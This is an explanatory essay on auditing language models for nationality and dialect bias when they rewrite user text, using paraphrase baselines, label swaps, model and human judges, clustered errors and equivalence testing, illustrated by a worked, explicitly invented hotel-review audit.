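| Qwen3 VL | 19% | 17% | 63% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% | 34% | 29% |

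None of the six had a significant preference. Four gave the native versions slightly higher marks for clarity, but this didn't noticeably change their overall scores.

The researchers also checked whether their test could detect a biased reviewer. On a subset of 126 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the native version 17% of the time and the non-native version 21% (p = 0.47). When they told it to give substantial weight to linguistic style, without mentioning native speakers, it preferred the native version 44% of the time and the non-native version 10%.

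So the two versions differed enough for Claude to favour one of them when the prompt encouraged it. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3 also developed significant preferences for the native version under the biased prompt. Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 did not, so the test may be unable to detect this bias in them, and their earlier lack of preference is less reassuring.

A second pair of rewrites varied how confident the papers sounded, and here all six models preferred the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher for 40% of the 504 papers and lower for 6%. If swapping the variety also makes a complaint more tentative, the tentativeness could change a model's output even if the variety has no effect.

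### From judging to rewriting

In these experiments, the models rated statements, advised users or reviewed papers. A model that rates a text lower because of its author's nationality may still correct the grammar in the same way. The instruction to preserve the content leaves less room for the model's opinion of the author to affect the rewrite. Models can also recognise a user's country without adapting their responses to it, as Miao and colleagues found with units of measurement.

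Country labels could also affect rewriting more than rating, because a rewrite involves choosing the wording of every sentence rather than a single number. If a label made each complaint slightly milder, the effect could add up over a whole review, even though a model asked to rate that review might give it the same score under every label. The evidence from judging shows that country labels can matter, but their effect on rewriting has to be measured in actual rewrites.

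### A harmless rewording can change as much as the label

If changing the reviewer's stated country changes a model's rewrites, the auditor still has to compare that change with the change caused by paraphrasing the prompt. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how easily a model's reaction to wording can look like bias.

One study used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family on 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing a sentence in each question, with the gender left alone, changed its answers on 14.1%. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

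Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the words in the prompt. The paraphrase changes only the words, so we can use it to estimate how much of the effect comes from wording.

The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the swap. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of patient descriptions and asked whether each patient could manage at home. The model changed 6% of its answers when they paraphrased 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they paraphrased 60%.

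They therefore measured the share of tokens that each swap changed and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the same share, aiming to match it within half a percentage point. In one 58-token message, the gender swap changed one token, so the matching paraphrase only replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

They used this baseline to re-examine an earlier study of medical advice, which had found that models were sensitive to the patient's gender and writing style. The earlier study used 100 patient descriptions and asked three yes-or-no questions about each. It changed the descriptions in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. With five measures and two models, this made 120 tests. After correction for multiple tests, only five were significant, none of them for gender. All five were for colourful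 language with the smaller model.

As a simpler placebo, Yang and colleagues started every description with the same irrelevant sentence: "A family member came with me to the appointment." Compared with this placebo, both kinds of style change produced several significant effects. The style changes affected much more text than the added sentence, so the comparison probably exaggerated their importance. A label swap has the same problem if its placebo line is much longer or shorter than the country label.

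A baseline this strict might hide every effect, so the researchers ran a positive control, a test in which the answer should change. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers for 87% and 96% of patients, far more than after a paraphrase.

As a negative control, they asked the same question with the patient one year older, which should have no effect. The larger model showed no effect. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

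### Running the same prompt again is not enough

An auditor could skip the paraphrases and run the original prompt repeatedly to see how much the output varies by chance. This takes less work, and the country label should at least change the output more than chance does. But repeated runs don't show how sensitive the model is to the wording of the prompt.

Yang and colleagues tested this with the patient descriptions by drawing ten answers to every prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, the change had a larger effect than repeated sampling could explain. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase. An auditor who relied on repeated sampling would have reported all 14 as real. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference between their results.

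### Small changes in a consistent direction

A model can be biased even when swapping a personal detail changes its outputs no more than a paraphrase does, if the swap pushes them all the same way. Yang and colleagues found an example when they asked two Qwen3 models for the profession of each person in a set of biographies of professors and nurses, then swapped the person's gender. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the swap than with a paraphrase.

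But changing a man's biography into a woman's consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. For a model that gave the two professions equal probability, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The Qwen3 models usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other, so the shift rarely changed their answer.

In the paper's set of 70 invented decisions about people, Llama-3.1-70B was on average one unit of log-odds more favourable when the prompt described a person as Black instead of white. None of the 14 comparisons between demographic groups was significant against the paraphrase baseline, but those tests measured how much the outputs changed and ignored the direction, so they can't rule out a consistent preference.

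An audit of rewriting should therefore record both. The figures in this table are invented.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in sentiment score | Average size of the change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt run again) | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| "visitor" becomes "guest" | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| "India" becomes "Canada" | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Changing the reviewer's country shifts review scores by as much as changing "visitor" to "guest". But "Canada" lowers scores on average, while "guest" raises some and lowers others. If the same result appeared with enough reviews, it would mean that the model makes reviews less favourable when told the reviewer is Canadian.

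### Adapting the baseline to rewriting

Yang and colleagues found that the most sensitive measures compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes", but these measures detect the change.

Next-token probabilities work for multiple-choice questions because the next token is the answer. But a rewritten review might begin with "The" whatever the country label, and we can infer almost nothing about the rest of the review from that token's probability. For some models, including Claude, outside researchers can't obtain these probabilities.

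An auditor can instead have the model produce, say, ten rewrites of each version and average their scores. If the model keeps a complaint about queues in nine of ten rewrites with one country label and six of ten with another, the second label may have made it less likely to keep the complaint. A single rewrite of each version could easily have shown no difference. Ten rewrites of one review are too few to establish an effect, but the same pattern across hundreds of reviews could be enough.

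Where the auditor paraphrases matters more for rewriting than for multiple choice. If the auditor changes "somewhat" to "fairly" in the review, the model may copy "fairly" into the rewrite, and the output then changes only because the review did. For a label swap, it is better to leave the review alone and change a word in the line above it, such as "visitor" to "guest". Replacing "India" with "Canada" also changes one word in that line, so the two edits are the same size.

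A variety swap changes the review itself, so the baseline must also include a paraphrase. A speaker of Indian English could reword the Indian version in Indian English, changing about as many words as the British version does. The auditor would then compare the model's rewrites of the two Indian versions to find the baseline.

Large changes are hard to match, though. When a change affected more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of Yang and colleagues' paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. The rest changed too little, which makes the baseline too low and can make the swap look more important than it is.

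One paraphrase is also too few, because any particular word may have its own effect. "Guest" might make the model slightly more polite, for example. The auditor could try 19 harmless rewordings of the label line and calculate the average change in sentiment for each. If replacing "India" with "Canada" has a larger effect than all 19, the result is unlikely to be an ordinary reaction to wording, because a harmless change would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20.

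### When the paraphrase changes the meaning

The baseline depends on paraphrases keeping the original meaning, but some may change it. "The queue was too much" is a complaint, but "the queue was very long" could be a neutral warning. If an auditor uses the second as a paraphrase of the first, it is reasonable for the model to rewrite them differently. This makes the baseline too high, so a real effect of the country label may not exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that it makes their test conservative.

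Using a language model to check the paraphrases is risky. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) planted changes of meaning, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams", in 80 passages and tested whether four models would wrongly approve them. When the planted change was the only edit, the models approved it in 47 of 301 valid responses (16%). When it was part of a broader rewrite, they approved it in 166 of 310 (54%). Adding a checklist to the prompt reduced this to 20 of 313 (6%).

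Human checks are feasible for small edits. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, one person examined 100 machine-made edits that a model had already accepted. The text's correct classification was unchanged in 94 of them, and most of the errors were subtle. An auditor could similarly have two speakers of the relevant variety check a random sample of paraphrases and variety swaps. A label swap needs no such check because it doesn't change the review, but its placebo lines and rewordings do need one.

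### Finding no difference

If a country label changes the model's rewrites no more than a paraphrase does, the label may still have an effect that the test was too small to detect. In the peer-review study, 62% of the 126 papers were ties for Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaving about 48 that could show a preference. With 80% power, a test on 48 papers can detect only a preference of about 70 to 30 or stronger. A test on the full set of 504 papers could detect one of about 60 to 40.

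Swapping the country label on the same reviews can be more precise than comparing different people's reviews. Suppose the label's effect varies across reviews with a standard deviation of 0.15, including the random variation left after averaging the rewrites. With 500 reviews, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.15/√500, or about 0.02. Comparing 500 reviews from one country with 500 from another, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group, could detect only a gap of 0.07 or more.

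The auditor can check the whole procedure with a positive control, as the peer-review study did. Here, the auditor would tell the model to soften complaints when the visitor is from India, then run the label swap as usual. If the scores don't reveal this deliberate bias, they can't be trusted to reveal a weaker one. A sentiment scorer might miss the bias even when human readers would notice it.

Even a large and sensitive label swap can miss bias if the review already reveals the reviewer's country. If a review uses "kindly" and gives prices in rupees, changing the label above it from "India" to "Canada" may not affect the model's output. A variety swap or a matched comparison of real reviews might still detect the bias.

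## How is a full audit designed, run and read?

A hotel-booking site plans to let guests ask a language model to polish their reviews before posting, and wants to know whether the model treats British and Indian guests alike. The site, the audit and its results are invented, but the methods come from published research. The auditor has 400 matched pairs of reviews, each with one by a British guest and one by an Indian guest of the same hotel. The two reviews have the same star rating and a similar length.

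### Choices to make before the first rewrite

The auditor writes a dated plan with two main outcomes. One is the matched country gap, the average sentiment shift of the Indian reviews minus that of the British ones. The other is the label effect, the change in a review's score when the prompt gives India instead of the United Kingdom as the reviewer's location. The audit also counts lost complaints and lost regional markers, but the verdict depends only on the two main outcomes.

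The plan also sets a tolerance, the largest difference the site would accept. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend fixing every such choice before looking at the data, because an auditor who picks the test or the tolerance afterwards can no longer rely on the stated error rates. They designed their protocol for prices and tried it on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. A draft insurance regulation in Colorado sets the tolerance at a 5% price gap.

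Reviews have no equivalent figure, so the auditor has to justify one. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a tolerance of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. The hotel auditor bases the tolerance on star ratings instead. Original reviews one star apart differ by 0.25 on the sentiment scale, so a tolerance of 0.05 equals a fifth of a star.

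In a pilot run, the difference between the two reviews in a pair has a standard deviation of 0.30. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the gap will be 0.30/√400, or 0.015. If the true gap is zero, the audit has about a 91% chance of confirming that it is smaller than 0.05.

### Requests that guests might really type

A gap that appears with one wording of the request might disappear with another, so the auditor needs several. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AUGMENT, a method for producing realistic paraphrases. The auditor chooses a kind of variation found among real users and gives a language model explicit rules for it. Each paraphrase must then pass checks that it follows the rules, keeps the meaning and sounds natural.

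One study tested five kinds of paraphrase: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. On a test of social bias, Llama-3-8B's accuracy changed by only 0.12% on average, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. Averaging over unspecified paraphrases would have hidden these opposite effects.

The automatic checks are unreliable for some kinds of variation. Chataigner and colleagues compared them with human judgements and found an F1 score of 91 for formal style but only 54 for changes of voice. People approved only 43% of the voice changes that passed the automatic checks. All their tests used multiple-choice questions, so the effects may be larger or smaller in rewriting tasks.

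Asking a model to imitate a group is also risky. In *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025) had Llama 2 paraphrase sentences in "male" and "female" styles. Predictions from a word-based gender tool matched 72% of the pairs when the prompt named only the group, and 64% when it also described the group's supposed style. More detailed instructions didn't make the imitation more convincing, at least for this old model.

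The hotel auditor collects real requests from the site's trial users and has British and Indian speakers check that the requests all mean the same thing. The final six include "Polish this review", "Make this sound better" and "Kindly polish the below review". The auditor uses all six with every review, so differences between the requests can't create a gap between the countries.

### Running the model

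Each request appears in four versions.

| Version | Line above the review |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| UK label | "Location: United Kingdom" |
| India label | "Location: India" |
| Reworded UK label | A harmless variation, such as "Country: United Kingdom" |

The last version provides the paraphrase baseline, and its wording differs for each of the six requests. The model rewrites every review five times for each request and version, because a single rewrite could be unusual. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with only one output per prompt, chance variation can look like an effect of the prompt. The total is 800 reviews × 6 requests × 4 versions × 5 repeats = 96,000 rewrites.

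The auditor records the exact model version, the date and time of each call, the length limit and any hidden instructions the site adds. Huang and Hooker also advise collecting all the outputs within a short period, in case the developer updates the model. Running the country-labelled versions of the reviews in random order helps because an update halfway through might otherwise affect only the outputs for reviews labelled India and look like bias.

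The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, should match the one the site will use. Setting it to zero makes the outputs more repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this can also spread the scores on different questions further apart. If a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, always choosing its most likely answer changes those scores to 100% and 0%. In the same way, a model that softens a complaint in 60% of rewrites might soften it every time at temperature zero.

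Some outputs won't be usable. The model may refuse to rewrite an angry review, reply to the guest instead, or stop mid-sentence at the length limit. The plan sets a generous limit and allows any output that reaches it one retry with a higher limit. It also has a fixed rule for removing introductions such as "Here is your polished review".

The auditor keeps refusals in the results as a separate outcome. In the audit, 1.5% of the rewrites of Indian reviews are unusable, compared with 0.5% for British reviews. The auditor leaves unusable rewrites out of the main analysis, then repeats it with each one counted as a shift of zero, because the site would publish the original review.

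*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) found that randomly deleting 3% of ratings hardly affected a similar analysis. But refusals aren't random, because a model is more likely to refuse some kinds of review than others. If the missing Indian rewrites would have had shifts 0.5 higher than the rest, leaving them out would lower the average Indian shift by about 0.0075.

### Scoring the rewrites with model judges

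Three language models from different developers, none of which did the rewriting, score the sentiment of every original review and every rewrite. The auditor averages their scores.

Using several judges matters because judges often disagree. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 responses. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In the safety test and a test of political ideology, standard errors that ignored such variation were 53% to 70% too small.

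Judges agree more about sentiment. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), differences between the texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores. The auditor can also cancel out a judge's general strictness by subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's, but this does not remove any tendency to score Indian English more harshly.

Information about the author or the text can bias a judge too. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Inside the Unfair Judge*, 2026) added statements to answers without changing the answers themselves, then had seven models score the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B across nine sets of questions.

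| Added statement | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Most reviewers found the answer unhelpful | −1.56 |
| The author belongs to a negatively perceived group, such as extremists | −0.94 |
| The author belongs to a positively perceived group | −0.19 |
| The answer has been carefully revised | +0.78 |

GPT-4.1 was less sensitive to negative statements in general. "An extremist" is a much more loaded description than "a visitor from India", so these results don't show how judges react to nationality. They are still a good reason to hide the reviewer's location from the judge, and the last row is a reason not to tell the judge which text is the polished version.

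Judges may also give longer texts higher scores. Kishore gave simulated judges this bias and found that the usual checks missed it. The judges' average correlated 0.88 with human ratings, and the two had almost identical means. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. If the rewriting model lengthens Indian reviews more than British ones, such a judge would create a false gap between the two countries' scores.

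The hotel auditor therefore has people rate each original review and one of its rewrites. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance is mainly for tests of what models can do, but this recommendation is just as useful here.

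The raters know both varieties of English but not which label the rewriting model saw. A colleague replaces the file names with random codes and keeps the key until the ratings are complete. At the end, the raters guess which label the model saw for each rewrite in a sample. If they do better than chance, something in the text revealed the label, such as a phrase the model added ("as a visitor from India").

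### The regression

A regression estimates several effects at once. The auditor fits this equation to the sentiment shift d of every rewrite:

d = a + b × Indian + c × UK label + e × India label + f × reworded label + prompt + pair + review + error

"Indian" is 1 for an Indian review and 0 for a British one. Each label term is 1 when the prompt contains that label and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Meaning | Invented estimate |
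|---|---|---|
| a | Average shift for British reviews without a label | +0.060 |
| b | Matched country gap, with the same label or none on both reviews | +0.040 |
| c | Effect of adding the UK label | +0.004 |
| e | Effect of adding the India label | +0.009 |
| f | Effect of adding the reworded UK label | +0.007 |
| prompt | How much one request raises or lowers all shifts | −0.02 to +0.02 |
| pair | How much the shifts in one matched pair differ from the average | One value per pair |
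| review | How much one review's shifts differ from what the other terms predict | One value per review |
| error | Whatever remains for a single rewrite | One value per rewrite |

Changing the label from the United Kingdom to India raises the score by e − c, or 0.005. The harmless rewordings raise it by f − c, or 0.003. The label effect therefore exceeds its baseline by 0.002.

The auditor checks that this average doesn't hide opposite effects by adding terms that let the labels affect each country's reviews differently. The results are 0.000 for Indian reviews and 0.004 for British ones, so no large effects have cancelled each other out.

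The error term contains more than random variation between rewrites. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) makes the same point about its similar equation for opinions about brands. In the hotel audit, the effect of the India label differs between reviews, and the equation has no term for this. The equation's default standard error for the label effect is less than 0.002. If the auditor instead calculates the effect separately for each review and uses the variation between reviews to estimate the standard error, it is 0.005.

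### Why five rewrites are not five observations

If a model softens a furious review once, it will probably soften it the next four times too, so five rewrites of one review don't count as five reviewers in the sample.

*GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for this problem. If each review has n rewrites, and ρ is the correlation between the shifts of two rewrites of the same review, then

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

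The design effect is the true variance of an average divided by the variance calculated as if the rewrites were independent. For five rewrites with a correlation of 0.7, it is 3.8, so the five provide about as much information as 5/3.8, or 1.3, independent observations.

Extra rewrites of each review therefore add little precision. Going from one rewrite per review to five lowers the standard error by 13%, and an unlimited number would lower it by only 16%. Doubling the number of reviews lowers it by 29%.

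Treating all 96,000 rewrites as independent would change the hotel audit's conclusion. The standard error of the country gap would be below 0.002 instead of 0.015. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.037 to 0.043, and the auditor would wrongly report that the gap was within the tolerance of 0.05.

Miller found errors of this kind in ordinary tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. This can be corrected by averaging the results for each passage, or here for each matched pair, and calculating the standard error from those averages. Clustered standard errors make the same correction within a regression. If several pairs come from the same hotel, the auditor should cluster by hotel. *GYROval* puts the minimum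 for reliable clustered standard errors at around 50 clusters.

How much repetition helps also depends on whether the audit is meant to cover only the reviews it tests or all similar reviews. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all similar questions. The 96,000 rewrites measure very precisely how the model treats these 800 reviews. But the site wants to know how the model will treat future guests' reviews, and the number of reviews tested limits how precisely the audit can estimate that.

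### Reading the two results

The matched gap is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.015, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that the model makes Indian reviews more favourable than British ones. But it also spans the 0.05 tolerance, so the gap could be acceptable or too large.

The label effect exceeds its baseline by 0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.012. The whole interval is far below the tolerance of 0.05, so the audit has ruled out a label effect that large. An ordinary significance test would have shown only that no effect was detected.

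Equivalence testing formalises this reasoning. It assumes that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance and looks for evidence that it is smaller, whereas an ordinary test assumes no difference and looks for evidence of one. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +0.05 or more and one against a difference of −0.05 or less. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor concludes that the difference lies between the two limits. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between those limits.

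The matched gap is 0.67 standard errors below 0.05, short of the 1.645 the test requires. The label effect is more than nine standard errors below 0.05.

Huang and Hooker use three verdicts: pass if the interval is entirely within the tolerance, fail if it is entirely outside, and insufficient information if it is only partly within. The table shows the audit's two results and three hypothetical ones.

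| Result | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Verdict with a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched gap, 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | Difference found | Insufficient information |
| Label effect, 0.002 | −0.008 to 0.012 | No difference found | Pass |
| Small audit, 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | No difference found | Insufficient information |
| Very large audit, 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Difference found | Pass |
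| Large gap, 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | Difference found | Fail |

A difference can be real and still small enough to accept, so the fourth row is not a contradiction. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a tolerance of 10 percentage points. All 12 models in the comparison passed the equivalence test, but four of them also showed a statistically significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

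If a report gives the smallest tolerance that each result would pass, readers who disagree with the auditor's tolerance can apply their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports these tolerances as about 0.010 for the label effect and about 0.065 for the matched gap.

The human ratings add some uncertainty. If the change in the judges' error between original and rewrite has a standard deviation of 0.10, correcting for it raises the gap's standard error from 0.015 to about 0.017, and the interval still runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. If the standard deviation were 0.30, the standard error would be 0.026 and the interval would include zero.

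More reviews could settle whether the gap is tolerable. If the true gap is 0.04, the audit needs about 5,600 pairs for an 80% chance of a pass, according to Huang and Hooker's formula, because it has to distinguish 0.04 from 0.05. If the true gap is 0.02, about 620 pairs are enough. The plan should specify in advance when the auditor will collect more reviews, because adding them until the verdict is favourable makes a false pass more likely.

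### What the results suggest about the cause

The gap is also about 0.04 among the rewrites without a label, so the label can't be causing it. Either the reviews themselves differ, or the judges are misreading them despite the correction. The model may be changing complaints in Indian English more than those in British English. Or it may soften all harsh reviews alike, and the Indian guests may have written harsher reviews than British guests who gave the same star rating.

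The small label effect makes it less likely that the model reacts to nationality itself, but doesn't rule it out, because many of the reviews may already have revealed where the reviewers came from. The site would hardly change the average sentiment of this model's rewrites by sending it guests' locations, and withholding the locations wouldn't remove the gap.

The next test should be a variety swap. If converting the Indian reviews into British English removes most of the gap, the variety of English is the likely cause. If the gap remains, the auditor should compare what the two groups of guests complained about and how strongly.

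### What the report must contain

Another researcher should be able to repeat the audit from the published report alone. Kishore's checklist for studies that use model judges covers many of the necessary items, and an audit of rewriting needs a few more:

- the dated plan, the reason for the tolerance, and every later change with its effect on the results
- the source of the reviews, what the location label records, the matching rules, and the number of reviews without a match
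- the full text of every request and label, and who checked that they were equivalent
- the rewriting model's exact version, the dates of the calls, the temperature, the length limit and any hidden instructions
- the numbers of pairs, reviews and rewrites, given separately
- the rules for unusable outputs, and how many there were for each country and label
- the judges' versions and instructions, the human raters' language backgrounds, their agreement with each other and with the judges, and the results of the check for length bias
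- the regression equation, every coefficient with its interval, and the method used to calculate the standard errors
- each country's average shift, as well as the gap between them
- the original reviews, all the rewrites and scores, and the code. If the site can't publish its guests' reviews, it should let other researchers apply for access. Developers also update and withdraw models, so the saved rewrites may eventually be the only way to check the result.
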